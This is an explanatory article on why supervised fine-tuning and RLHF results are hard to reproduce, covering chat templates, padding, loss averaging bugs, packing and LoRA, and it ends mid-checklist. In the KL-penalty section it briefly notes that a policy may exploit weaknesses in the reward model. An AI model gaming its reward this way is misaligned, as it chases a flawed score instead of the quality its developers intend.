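# Reproducibility of supervised fine-tuning and RLHF experiments, and what modular toolkits do about it

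## What post-training involves and what it means to reproduce it

A large language model starts out as a base model, a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word). Post-training is all the training that comes after that. Developers use it to turn a program that continues text into one that answers questions, follows instructions or solves mathematics problems. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to predict the tokens of example responses. In preference optimisation, it learns from pairs of responses that people have ranked. In reinforcement learning, it produces its own responses, and a score determines which ones become more probable. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), that score comes from a second network trained on human preferences. In other kinds of reinforcement learning, it comes from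 a program that checks the answer.

Papers on post-training usually report a method, a base model, a dataset and some scores. Another team that uses the same method, model and data often gets different scores, because a run uses many programs and each contains choices that the paper leaves out. Toolkits such as TRL, verl, OpenRLHF and AlignTune put some of those choices into shared code. Whether that makes results reproducible depends on which choices remain outside that code and on what counts as reproducing a result.

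### One pipeline from base model to score

*The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (Huang, Noukhovitch et al., 2024) openly rebuilds a 2020 OpenAI experiment in which a model learns to write short "TL;DR" summaries of Reddit posts. It uses Pythia base models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. Hugging Face's Transformers library supplies the model code, DeepSpeed helps fit the model into GPU memory, Accelerate launches the jobs, and Weights & Biases logs the training curves. The outcome therefore depends on the versions of several packages, whatever the training method.

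Supervised fine-tuning comes first. The data are 116,722 posts with summaries that people wrote, and a tokenizer converts each text into a list of integers. Training then lowers the token loss

$$L_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $x$ is the prompt (here the post), $y_t$ is token number $t$ of the example summary, $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before it, and $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that the model with weights $\theta$ assigns. A token to which the model gave probability 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss, and one to which it gave 0.01 adds 4.6, so most of the pressure falls on tokens that the model found surprising. The step hands on a set of weights, which later steps use three times over. They are the starting point of the policy (the model under training, seen as a probability distribution over responses), they serve as the frozen reference policy,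 and the reward model grows out of them too. A mistake in SFT therefore reaches everything downstream.

The next step is to collect preference data. Several models each write a summary of the same post, and a human labeller marks the better of two. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, explain that this method is used because people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one. The result is a file of triples, each with a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected response. The summarisation dataset has 92,858 triples for training.

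To build the reward model, Huang and colleagues take the SFT model and add a single linear layer that outputs one number, the score $r_\phi(x, y)$. They train it on the triples with the pairwise loss

$$L_R(\phi) = -\mathbb{E}\,\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x, y_c) - r_\phi(x, y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

in which $y_c$ is the chosen response, $y_r$ the rejected one, and $\mathbb{E}$ an average over the dataset. The function $\sigma$ turns a gap between two scores into a probability that the labeller prefers the first. Equal scores give 50 per cent and a gap of 2 gives 88 per cent. Only the gap enters, and so, as Liu and colleagues point out, adding the same constant to every score leaves the fit unchanged. Two reward models can agree with the labels equally well and still put their scores at quite different levels, which matters to any later code that clips or thresholds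 the raw number.

The reward model outputs a score at every token position, and Huang and colleagues use only the score at the token that marks the end of the response. In an example they print, that score is 0.65, the one before it is 0.24, and the one before that is −1.83. An off-by-one error would change the reward without raising an error message.

For tasks whose answers a program can check, a verifier replaces the reward model. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) distinguishes preference tuning, where a learned model scores the output, from cases where a program such as a unit test or an exact-match check does. A verifier needs no preference data or training, but it does need code to extract the final answer from free text, and two teams can write that code differently.

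Then the reinforcement learning proper. The policy samples a response to each prompt (a rollout), the reward model or verifier scores it, and the training code subtracts a penalty for drifting away from the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The goal is

$$\max_\theta \ \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi_\theta}\, r_\phi(x,y) \;-\; \beta\, \mathbb{E}_x\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

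The second term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average of $\log(\pi_\theta / \pi_{\text{ref}})$ over responses that the policy itself produces. It is zero when the two policies coincide. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly divergence from the reference is penalized. With $\beta = 0.05$, a response that is ten times as probable under the policy as under the reference loses about 0.12 in reward. Liu and colleagues warn that without the penalty, the policy may exploit weaknesses in the reward model instead of writing better responses.

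Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is the classic way to pursue this goal. It needs an advantage $A_t$, a measure of how much better a token turned out than a baseline, and it gets the baseline from a further network, the value model. It also needs the ratio between the probability of the token now and its probability at the time of sampling:

$$\rho_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}, \qquad J_{\text{PPO}} = \mathbb{E}\,\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\ \text{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\,A_t\big)$$

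Training raises $J_{\text{PPO}}$. The clip limits the ratio to between $1-\varepsilon$ and $1+\varepsilon$, often 0.8 and 1.2. With an upper limit of 1.2, if a token has a positive advantage and its probability has already risen by 30 per cent, the objective counts only a 20 per cent rise, and raising the probability further gains nothing. The objective uses the smaller of the clipped and unclipped terms, so a token whose probability has moved in the wrong direction is still corrected in full.

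Right after sampling, the old and new policies are the same, so every ratio of their probabilities should equal 1. Huang and colleagues switch off dropout (the random disabling of units during training) because it makes the ratios differ from 1 even in the first pass over the data. The ratios can also differ from 1 because many current systems sample with one program, such as vLLM, and compute gradients with another, such as FSDP. The two programs can assign slightly different probabilities to the same token under the same weights.

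Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) keeps the clipped ratio and drops the value model, a saving for which, according to Verma, the DeepSeekMath paper introduced it. The policy samples a group of $G$ responses to one prompt, and response $i$, with reward $r_i$, gets the advantage

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{s_r}$$

where $\bar{r}$ is the mean of the group's rewards and $s_r$ their standard deviation. Every token in the response shares this advantage. Take four attempts at a mathematics problem of which the verifier accepts one. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, their mean is 0.25 and their standard deviation 0.43, so the correct attempt gets about +1.7 and the others about −0.6 each. If all four are right, or all four wrong, every advantage is zero and the reward contributes nothing to the update from that prompt.

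Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips both the reward model and the sampling. It trains the SFT model on the preference triples with

$$L_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}\,\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}\right)$$

The DPO loss is the pairwise reward-model loss with a response's score replaced by $\beta$ times the log of the ratio between its probability under the policy and its probability under the reference model. Training widens the gap in this score between chosen and rejected responses. DPO's appeal is largely practical, because it holds two models in memory while PPO typically needs three or four. TRL, Hugging Face's library of post-training algorithms, includes an implementation of DPO.

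In the last step, evaluation code prompts the finished model and scores its output. Huang and colleagues had GPT-3.5 compare each generated summary with the human one and reported how often the generated summary won. For standard benchmarks, most people use an evaluation harness such as lm-eval, which is shared code that prompts the model, extracts its answers and computes the scores. Researchers usually publish only the scores.

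Weights, token lists, triples, rewards and probabilities thus pass between programs, and two teams can handle each handoff differently even when their method sections are identical. The written description can also be wrong. Huang and colleagues noticed that OpenAI's paper gives the spread of the reward layer's initial weights as $1/(d+1)$, where $d$ is the width of the model, while OpenAI's code uses $1/\sqrt{d+1}$. For a model of width 4,096, these values differ by a factor of 64. A team with only the paper would have used a different initialization from OpenAI's without being able to tell.

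### What counts as getting the same result

Gundersen (2020), in *The Fundamental Principles of Reproducibility*, surveyed well over a dozen definitions of reproducibility and related terms and found that they conflict. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (2020), by the organisers of a large machine-learning conference, calls work reproducible if the same data and the same tools give the same result. It uses "replicable" when the data are new, "robust" when the tools are new, and "generalisable" when both are. The discussion below uses three levels of reproducibility throughout.

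Exact reproduction means that a rerun produces bit-identical final weights, sampled tokens and scores. Statistical reproduction means that a rerun gives results from the same distribution, so individual scores may differ but their average and spread agree. Conclusion-level reproduction means that an independent implementation leads to the same finding, even if the numbers differ.

*Unreproducible Research is Reproducible* (Bouthillier, Laurent and Vincent, 2019) uses a very similar scale, with levels called methods, results and inferential reproducibility, but its middle level already requires a reimplementation. Gundersen uses the word "reproducibility" only when independent investigators draw the same conclusions, and grades it by whether the raw outcome, the analysis or only the interpretation matches.

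The summarisation experiment reproduced OpenAI's result at one level but not at the others. It was not an exact reproduction, because Huang and colleagues used different base models with a different tokenizer, and a single learning rate for all three training stages where OpenAI had searched for a good one at each. There is also no reason to expect the win rates to come from the same distribution. But OpenAI's finding that larger models end up writing better summaries held, even though nearly every part of the setup had changed. As model size increased, SFT models scored higher on word overlap with the human summaries, reward models predicted held-out preferences more accurately, and the final policies won more comparisons. The team trained with four random seeds and included the runs that failed. The evidence is still limited to one dataset of Reddit posts, with one language model as the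 judge.

The opposite case, in which others can regenerate a result exactly but its conclusion doesn't hold more generally, is easier to produce and harder to notice. Bouthillier and colleagues trained popular image classifiers repeatedly, changing only the seed that sets the initial weights and the order of the data. On MNIST, a simple handwritten-digit dataset, the ranking of eight network designs varied greatly between seeds; on the harder CIFAR100 it was more stable. If someone had fixed the seed, trained each design once on MNIST and published the ranking with the code, others could have regenerated that ranking exactly, but a different seed would very likely have changed it. Fixing the seed hides this variation and limits the conclusion to that one seed.

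The level of reproduction a claim needs depends on what the claim is about. Checking that "these weights score 71 on this test" takes the weights and the evaluation code. Most papers claim something wider, for example that one training method beats another. Bouthillier and colleagues call the result of a single training run an instance of a model, and consider a conclusion about the model very weak if it rests on one instance. A claim about a method needs conclusion-level reproduction. Because the finding is nearly always a difference between averages, it also needs statistical evidence from several runs of each method, with an estimate of the spread.

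Exact reproduction seems more useful than that implies, and more useful than Gundersen allows. Gundersen argues that when someone else runs the same program on the same hardware, it only means that another person pushes the button, which has "little if any value". But rerunning the program can reveal a missing file, an unreported setting or a number that the code never produced. It is even more useful in debugging, because if two runs should match bit for bit, the first place where they differ points to the cause.

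He makes a stronger, related argument that running the same code on the same data supports a hypothesis only for that code and data, whereas a new implementation on new data makes the conclusion independent of both. This complicates the case for shared toolkits. As more laboratories train with one library, they can rerun each other's work more easily, but each rerun tests less because an error in the library's loss function will affect them all.

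### The precedent in deep reinforcement learning

*The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) still lists differing implementations of the same algorithm as a threat to reproducible results. Henderson, Islam and colleagues documented the problem in 2017, in programs that learn to control simulated bodies. Their paper, *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, compared three public codebases for trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), the method that PPO refined. With the same hyperparameters on the same simulated running task, the codebases reached average returns of 1,939, 834 and 205. PPO scored 2,201 on that task, which was either slightly higher than TRPO's score or more than ten times as high, depending on the TRPO codebase.

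Random seeds alone could also produce misleading results. The team ran one TRPO configuration with ten seeds, averaged the runs in two groups of five and got significantly different learning curves (p = 0.0016). The p-value deserves some caution because ten runs can be split into two groups of five in 126 ways, and some splits will show large differences by chance. But five runs was a respectable number by the field's standards, and the two averages would have looked like results from two different algorithms.

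In *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) tested the accepted explanation for PPO's advantage over TRPO, which was PPO's clipped ratio. They found nine other details in the standard PPO code, including reward scaling and a decaying learning rate, that the PPO paper barely described or left out. When they added details of this kind to TRPO, it scored 1,030 on a simulated humanoid, compared with 806 for PPO and 586 for plain TRPO. PPO without the clip did about as well there as PPO with it. Anyone can repeat the result that PPO beats TRPO by running the two standard programs, but the conclusion that clipping explains the advantage fails.

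The results were less clear on a walking task, where PPO still outperformed the improved TRPO and did worse without the clip. The search over settings was also wider for the altered versions than for standard PPO. All of these experiments trained tiny networks from scratch, so the sizes of the effects are a poor guide to language models with billions of parameters, though the warning about how to compare methods carries over better.

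### AlignTune's diagnosis

Lyngkhoi, Chawla and colleagues (2026) built AlignTune, a toolkit that puts two existing training libraries, TRL and Unsloth, behind one interface. They name three obstacles to reproducible work on language models.

Backend interference is the most concrete of the three obstacles. A backend is the software that carries out the training. Unsloth gains its speed partly by replacing pieces of the Transformers library in memory for the whole process, so a TRL run in the same environment can pick up the changes unintentionally. According to Lyngkhoi and colleagues, identical configurations can then train differently depending on the order in which a script imports its packages. Reward fragmentation is their term for reward code being scattered across trainers, which makes it hard to establish afterwards which reward applied in which experiment. The third obstacle, irreproducible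 pipelines, covers the improvised scripts each team uses to connect data, settings, training and evaluation.

All three are plausible, and the paper treats them as "first-order obstacles". If they are the main causes of failed reproductions, two teams that remove them should get similar results. Older experiments give some reason to doubt this. The ten TRPO runs of Henderson and colleagues shared a codebase, a configuration and a reward function, so none of AlignTune's three obstacles was present, yet the averages still differed. The details that Engstrom and colleagues uncovered were in the implementation of the algorithm, and a common interface that routes a job to TRL or Unsloth still uses that library's loss code.

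The diagnosis leaves out variation between seeds, differences in how libraries implement the same objective, and numerical differences between the program that generates samples and the one that trains the model. It also blurs the distinction between running a comparable experiment and getting bit-identical results. Lyngkhoi and colleagues write that each of their configurations specifies the model, dataset, hyperparameters and training duration "for exact reproducibility". Those four items give another team most of what it needs to run a comparable experiment, but they don't guarantee bit-identical results. These can also depend on the hardware, operating system and compiler settings, all of which Gundersen lists among the reasons the same experiment gives different outcomes on different computers.

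## Data formatting and loss computation in supervised fine-tuning

A configuration can list the model, dataset, hyperparameters and training duration without specifying how the code converts a stored conversation into a list of integers, which of those integers count towards the loss, or how it averages that loss. A training example in which a user asks for the capital of Australia and the assistant answers "Canberra" goes through several steps before it changes any weight, and two teams can handle each step differently.

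### From a conversation to a list of tokens

The first step is to apply the chat template, a small program, usually shipped with the tokenizer, that joins the messages into one string and adds markers to show where the user's turn begins and ends and where the assistant's begins. Templates differ in their markers and line breaks, and some insert a default system message (general instructions to the assistant) that isn't in the dataset.

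*Tulu 3* (2024), an open recipe for post-training Llama models, compares five chat templates on an intermediate version of its SFT data, with Llama 3.0 as the base model. Average benchmark scores ranged from 51.6 with Llama 3's own template to 53.0 with a variant that ends assistant messages with an end-of-text token instead of a line break. Removing one line break from the older Tülu template raised the average from 52.6 to 52.8. The Llama 3 template scored clearly lower than the other four, but those four lie within 0.4 points of each other and could easily change places in a rerun, since scores for the later 8B model varied from 59.8 to 60.1 across five seeds.

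Fine-tuning without the chat template can weaken a model's ability to follow instructions. *The Future of Facts* (2026) describes fine-tuning models that already followed instructions on factual sentences. Training on the bare sentences strongly degraded that ability, so the team formatted every sentence as a user message.

Naming the chat template may not be enough to reproduce the token sequences used in training. *Bittensor Agent Arenas as a Trajectory Primitive* (2026) describes training a shopping agent on Qwen3-4B. Hugging Face's standard template function produced sequences that differed by about twenty tokens from the rows in the exported training data, so the team switched to a separate formatting package and recorded its version number.

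The tokenizer then converts the string to integers. Most tokenizers treat "Canberra" with and without a leading space as different tokens. In their summarisation experiment, Huang and colleagues therefore put a space before each summary and made sure the prompt did not end with one.

Long examples also need truncation. Huang and colleagues limited prompts to 512 tokens and dropped the last paragraph of a post that was too long, which reduced one 519-token prompt to 449 tokens. Cutting off the last seven tokens instead would have removed the closing "TL;DR:" that signals where the summary starts. In SFT, the cut often falls on the response. An older version of Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* gives a default limit of 1,024 tokens, or less if the model's maximum is lower. Under that default, a 5,000-token worked solution loses about the last four-fifths of its text, including the final answer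 and the token that marks the end.

### Padding and the token that ends a response

The trainer next builds a second list, the labels, which gives the correct token at each position. It masks positions that should not count toward the loss by setting their labels to −100, a value that the loss function skips.

Padding is the most common reason to mask. A GPU processes several examples at once as a rectangular block of numbers, so the code fills up the shorter ones with a padding token. Many base models come without a padding token, and a common workaround is to reuse the end-of-text token. If its ID is 0, the correct sequence for the response is "Can", "berra", ".", 0, and the code adds two more zeros to reach the length of the longest example. If the masking code then writes −100 at every position with ID 0, it masks the genuine end-of-text token as well as the two padding tokens.

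| Token | Separate padding token | End-of-text reused as padding |
|---|---|---|
| "Can" | counts | counts |
| "berra" | counts | counts |
| "." | counts | counts |
| end-of-text | counts | masked |
| padding (two positions) | masked | masked |

The loss still falls and nothing looks wrong during training. But no gradient raises the probability of end-of-text after a complete answer, and the sampling program stops only when the model produces that token. According to Huang and colleagues, a model trained this way often keeps writing summary text without stopping. RLHF may then appear to have caused the long outputs, when the fault came from the SFT stage.

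A dedicated padding token solves the problem. For models without one, *Supervised In-Context Fine-Tuning for Generative Sequence Labeling* (2025) recommends a reserved token or, for Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, the token for unknown words. The code can also mask by position, setting labels to −100 only where it added padding. A test in Hugging Face's TRL code pads a two-token example to three positions and checks that the two original labels are unchanged and the third is −100.

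A model can also learn to end its answers with a token that the sampling program doesn't treat as a stopping point. The base version of Qwen2.5-1.5B has one end-of-text token in its tokenizer settings, but its chat template ends each turn with a different one. According to a copy of the TRL guide hosted by Mintlify, users should set the end-of-text token to match the template.

### Loss on the prompt or only on the response

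The prompt is also part of the training sequence, and the model can either learn to predict it or use it only as context. Most SFT work masks the prompt so that it serves only as context. In TRL, the default depends on how the dataset stores each example. According to Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, data with separate prompt and completion fields gets loss on the completion only, while data stored as a list of messages needs an extra setting for assistant-only loss. Two teams using the same library and the same text can therefore train on different tokens if they store their examples differently.

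The setting for assistant-only loss requires template markers that show which text the assistant produced. The Qwen template in the Bittensor project lacked them, so the standard function could not compute the mask. TRL's older masking code ran on the same data, but it silently masked past the boundary of the assistant's turn, because Qwen3's template removes the closing marker from all assistant turns except the last. *Bielik 11B v2 Technical Report* (2025), on a Polish language model, describes masking both user instructions and "control tokens". Anyone copying that rule needs to know whether it covers the marker that closes the assistant's turn, because if that marker is masked, SFT never trains the model to stop.

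In *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization*, Chatterjee, Bhatia and colleagues (2025) multiplied the loss on prompt tokens by a weight $\lambda_p$ and the loss on response tokens by $\lambda_r$, trying the values 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1 for each. They fine-tuned 525 models from five base models of roughly 1 to 8 billion parameters and three datasets of 1,000 to 150,000 examples, and compared their average scores on five benchmarks. The usual response-only loss ($\lambda_p=0$, $\lambda_r=1$) was not the best setting for any of the 15 combinations of base model and dataset. Full weight on both prompt and response ($\lambda_p=\lambda_r=1$) was best for one. The best setting beat response-only loss by an average of 6.55 per cent in relative terms. For Mistral-7B on the Alpaca-Cleaned dataset, the score rose from 53.24 to 64.02.

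The average probably overstates what a team could gain. The 525 training runs cover 35 usable weightings in each of 15 combinations, so each setting was trained only once. The best of 35 runs will usually beat one fixed run even if the weights have no effect, and the winner was scored on the same benchmarks used to select it. Five of the 35 weightings give the prompt zero weight and differ only by a constant factor on the loss, which Adam-type optimisers largely cancel. If these five are nearly equivalent, the conventional one would come first among them only about a fifth of the time. The gain was below 5 per cent in nine of the 15 combinations, which could well come from picking the best run. The gains for Llama-3-8B, between 11 and 16 per cent on all three datasets, are harder to explain this way.

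A smaller comparison found a similar result. In *Improving Multilingual Math Reasoning for African Languages* (2025), Llama 3.1 8B Instruct was trained on 30,000 synthetic examples and averaged 39.4 with loss on the whole text and 38.7 with the prompt masked. Without English and French, the averages were 31.8 and 29.7. Whichever choice is better, masking has to stay the same when an experiment compares something else. *MathShikkha* (2026) compares training on bare answers with training on worked solutions to mathematics problems in Bangla, and uses the same masking code for both, since different masking would make it impossible to tell what caused a difference in scores.

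### Packing and dropout

Padding wastes computation. The alternative is packing, which puts several examples one after another in a single sequence, so a question about Australia's capital may share its sequence with a recipe and some Python code. *Packing Analysis* (Wang, Wang et al., 2024) distinguishes two methods. Random packing joins the whole dataset into one long text and cuts it at fixed intervals. This can leave a question at the end of one sequence and its answer at the start of the next, where the model has to predict "Canberra" without having seen the question. Greedy packing sorts the examples by length and fits as many whole ones as it can into each sequence, which makes their order less random.

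Packing can also let one example influence another, because each token in an ordinary causal language model can attend to everything before it in the sequence. The Python code would then become context for the answer about Australia. *HSAP* (2026) calls this cross-contamination and says that the attention library FlashAttention can prevent it if the trainer passes it the point where each example ends. *NSP* (2026), also about efficient training on long sequences, describes the complete remedy, which combines a mask that confines attention to one example with position numbers adjusted for each example.

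It is less clear how much the leak matters for SFT. Wang and colleagues argue that the end-of-text token between examples is enough for the model to tell them apart. *KORMo* (2025), on a Korean reasoning model, reports an average score of 44.48 per cent with attention confined to each document and 43.38 per cent with ordinary causal attention. That comparison came from pre-training a small stand-in model, so it provides little evidence about the size of the effect on short conversations.

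Wang and colleagues compared padding and packing in SFT, using Llama 3 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters and four datasets of 69,000 to 1.2 million conversations. Models trained with packing did better on average, and the gap grew with model size. However, packing a dataset of only single-turn conversations could significantly lower scores on few-shot benchmarks, in which the prompt includes solved examples.

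Packing also changes what "batch size" means. With padding and a batch size of 64, one pass over a dataset of 50,000 examples averaging 500 tokens takes 782 updates. If the code packs eight examples into each 4,000-token sequence, each batch holds 512 examples and one pass takes 98 updates. Wang and colleagues found that the usual proportional relation between batch size and learning rate no longer held under packing. *Agaram 2.5B* (2026), on a Tamil language model, avoids the ambiguity by giving the batch size as 65,536 tokens per update, with sequences of up to 8,192 tokens.

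The dropout setting is easier to report, but papers often omit it. With dropout on, two passes over the same example give different losses. Huang and colleagues turned it off in both SFT and PPO. The Bittensor team discovered in a practice run that their code was sampling responses with the model still in training mode, so dropout was corrupting the generated text.

### Averaging the loss over micro-batches

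The code has to combine the losses for all unmasked tokens into one number. A batch is often too large for GPU memory, so the trainer splits it into micro-batches, computes a gradient for each, adds the gradients up and then updates the weights once. This method, called gradient accumulation, should give the same update as processing the whole batch together.

Let micro-batch $k$ have $n_k$ response tokens with a summed loss of $S_k$, and let there be $K$ micro-batches. The mean loss per token is

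$$L_{\text{token}} = \frac{\sum_k S_k}{\sum_k n_k}$$

Many trainers instead took the mean within each micro-batch and then averaged the means:

$$L_{\text{naive}} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_k \frac{S_k}{n_k}$$

Suppose micro-batch A has 10 response tokens with a mean loss of 2.0, and micro-batch B has 90 with a mean loss of 1.0. The summed losses are 20 and 90, so the mean over all tokens is 110 / 100 = 1.10. The mean of the two micro-batch means is (2.0 + 1.0) / 2 = 1.50.

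The distorted weights do more harm than the wrong number in the log. In the correct average, every token has weight 1/100. In the mean of means, a token in A has weight 1/2 × 1/10 = 1/20, five times what it should be, and a token in B has 1/2 × 1/90 = 1/180, a little over half. A token in the short answer therefore has nine times the weight of one in the long answer, only because of how the code divided the batch. A different micro-batch size changes the weights again. The two formulas agree if all micro-batches have the same number of response tokens. *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (Limozin, Durech et al., 2026) traces the error to code that trainers inherited from pre-training, where packing keeps these counts equal. The same distortion appears when several GPUs each compute a mean and the code averages those means.

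A team may also want every conversation to count equally, regardless of length. Averaging the loss by conversation is a legitimate choice if the team makes it deliberately and the result doesn't depend on the micro-batch size. *Agaram 2.5B* lists both token-averaged and conversation-averaged loss among its SFT runs.

### Discovery, repair and later errors

The error became widely known in October 2024, when Benjamin Marie noticed that training loss was higher with gradient accumulation than with the full batch, although the two should match. Unsloth's *Bugs in LLM Training* (2024) credits Marie with rediscovering the error and a developer it names as Zhaofeng with first finding it in 2021. Unsloth's developers, Daniel and Michael Han, showed that the cause was the averaging, not rounding as many people had thought. When they removed the denominator from the loss, the curves for different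 micro-batch sizes coincided.

They also trained small add-on matrices (LoRA adapters) with an effective batch of 16, split in different ways, and measured the distance between the resulting weights and those from full-batch training. Rounding alone accounted for a distance of 0.0068. With the faulty averaging, the distance grew from 0.0196 to 0.0286 as the number of accumulation steps increased. The page also includes a proof that the faulty loss is always higher, but the proof assumes that every sequence has the same total loss, whatever its length. If the 10 tokens in A instead had a mean loss of 1.0 and the 90 in B had 2.0, the correct token mean would be 1.90, while the faulty mean of means would still be 1.50.

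The error affected the Trainer in Hugging Face's Transformers library and much of the software built on it. The model code returned a mean loss by default, which the Trainer used without accounting for the total number of tokens. Hugging Face's *Fixing Gradient Accumulation* (2024), published a day after Unsloth's report, describes the fix, in which the model code sums the token losses and divides by the token count for all micro-batches, which the Trainer supplies. *Tulu 3* reports that its team encountered the same problem independently. The team noticed that models trained with its own framework, Open-Instruct, scored differently from models trained on other hardware, and traced most of the gap to this averaging. It switched to a plain sum over tokens, which needs no denominator but requires a new learning rate. *Fixing It in Post* (2025) confirms that Open-Instruct still sums by default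 where other libraries average, so a learning rate copied from one to the other has a different effect.

Related errors have kept appearing. A user described an inflated loss in Transformers 4.46.1 in the Hugging Face forum post *Bug in gradient accumulation training_step in huggingface Trainer*. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025) lists a Transformers bug that made the gradient norm (the overall size of the gradient) grow with the number of accumulation steps, and describes a long history of such errors returning after developers patched them. Unsloth contributor mmathew23 explained in a proposed code change that Transformers 4.57 divided the loss a second time for Qwen3-VL and Gemma 3 after Unsloth had already scaled it. DeepSpeed's *Fix shared loss gradient accumulation* (2026) fixes a case where a loss combined two passes through the model but the code scaled the gradient of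 only one.

A custom loss function can reintroduce the averaging error even when the library code is correct. Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* now instructs users who write their own loss function to accept the token count as an argument. If they don't, the Trainer divides the loss by the number of accumulation steps, so a function that returns a mean produces a mean of means.

The audit by Limozin and colleagues is the best measurement of the effects of such bugs. They found that OpenRLHF, LLaMA-Factory and early versions of verl all took the mean of means. They also found a more serious bug in DeepSpeed, dating from September 2024. DeepSpeed can save GPU memory by keeping the optimiser's data in the computer's main memory, which is called offloading. The faulty code copied only the first micro-batch's gradient there, so with eight micro-batches, seven-eighths of each batch had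 no effect on the weights. TRL, OpenRLHF and LLaMA-Factory can all run on DeepSpeed, so all three had the bug when using offloading.

The audit trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 46,000 mathematics problems with worked solutions, using three seeds for each version of the code. The averages cover five mathematics benchmarks and one general-knowledge benchmark:

| Code used for SFT | Average score (± standard deviation) |
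|---|---|
| OpenRLHF with both bugs | 48.3 ± 0.8 |
| Averaging corrected | 49.1 ± 0.9 |
| Offloading corrected | 53.4 ± 0.4 |
| Both corrected | 54.0 ± 0.2 |
| verl, an independent implementation | 53.8 ± 0.1 |

The offloading bug causes nearly all of the 5.7-point loss. Correcting the averaging adds 0.8 or 0.6 points, depending on whether the offloading bug is still present, and the 0.8-point gain is no larger than the spread between seeds. The averaging error, which caused the alarm in 2024, therefore seems to have had a modest effect here, although the effect could be larger on a dataset with more uneven response lengths.

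The 5.7-point difference changed the conclusions of several papers. These papers had claimed that "mixed-policy" methods, which blend SFT and reinforcement learning, beat the usual approach of SFT followed by reinforcement learning. According to the audit, several of those claims rested on SFT baselines trained with the faulty code. With correct code, SFT followed by reinforcement learning averaged 57.0 on six mathematics benchmarks, against 53.2 for the best mixed method, SRFT. On benchmarks outside mathematics, SRFT stayed ahead, 62.5 to 59.9. Limozin and colleagues could not confirm exactly how every baseline was trained, and their experiments cover only two base models trained on mathematics.

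One of their side results shows that ordinary published settings can matter as much as hidden bugs. SRFT's baseline used a learning rate ten times lower than the others, a larger batch and a different schedule. Rerunning it with those settings on correct code gave an average of 48.3, the same as the version with both bugs.

### LoRA, quantised weights and fused kernels

So far every weight in the model has been trainable. Many SFT runs use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes each chosen weight matrix $W$ and trains two thin matrices beside it:

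$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}\,BA$$

The rank $r$ is the inner dimension shared by $B$ and $A$. At rank 16, LoRA trains about 131,000 parameters for a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix instead of 16.8 million. The adapter's contribution is multiplied by $\alpha/r$, so with $\alpha$ fixed at 32, doubling the rank from 16 to 32 lowers the factor from 2 to 1. Two runs labelled "LoRA" can differ in rank, scale, adapter dropout and which layers get adapters.

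QLoRA also stores the frozen weights in 4 bits instead of 16, which shrinks a 7-billion-parameter model from 14 gigabytes to about 3.5. The code rounds each weight to one of the 16 levels that 4 bits can represent, scaled for its block of weights. The adapter then trains on top of a slightly different base model and partly learns to compensate for the rounding. Attaching it later to the 16-bit weights therefore produces a different model from the one that was trained. This can happen unintentionally. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026) lists a fault in which the sampling program vLLM loads a QLoRA model in 16 bits because it cannot read some 4-bit files.

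Switching between TRL and Unsloth can change the precision of the base model's weights. AlignTune offers LoRA and 4-bit training with both backends, but Lyngkhoi and colleagues attribute Unsloth's speed and memory savings to quantisation and optimised kernels. Their sample Unsloth script, which runs DPO, loads a Llama checkpoint already quantised to 4 bits. If a team follows that pattern for SFT and compares the result with TRL on 16-bit weights, the two runs differ in base model as well as backend.

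A kernel is a program that carries out one operation on the GPU. A fused kernel combines several operations, such as the last layer and the loss, so that the GPU does not have to store intermediate results. The formula stays the same, but the order of additions may change, and rounding can make the result depend on that order. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 gives 0 when computed from left to right, because the 1 is lost in rounding, but it gives 1 if the subtraction comes first. Differences in a real kernel are usually far smaller, but they are enough to prevent identical weights after training.

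The format of the trained weights can have a larger effect. *Agaram 2.5B* reports that most of its SFT runs updated weights directly in bf16, a 16-bit format with low precision, and that many small updates were lost to rounding. A bf16 weight near 0.02 can change only in steps of about 0.00012, so adding 0.00001 leaves it unchanged, no matter how many times training repeats the update. Keeping a 32-bit master copy of the weights avoids this. Two runs with the same learning rate effectively train at different speeds if only one keeps a master copy.

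### What an SFT configuration has to state

Another team can rebuild the run only if the configuration, or a file next to it, states the following:

- the exact versions of the model and tokenizer, with the padding token, the end-of-text token and the marker that closes a turn;
- the full text of the chat template, including any default system message, and the version of the code that applies it;
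- the maximum length, and which part of a longer example the code removes;
- which tokens count towards the loss and with what weight, in particular the closing marker of each assistant turn;
- the packing method, and whether attention and position numbers stay separate for each example;
- the batch size in examples and in tokens, the micro-batch size, the number of accumulation steps and the number of GPUs;
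- whether the loss is a sum, a mean over tokens or a mean over examples, and whether that holds across the whole batch;
- the optimiser, learning rate, schedule, gradient clipping and number of updates;
- dropout in the model and in any adapter;
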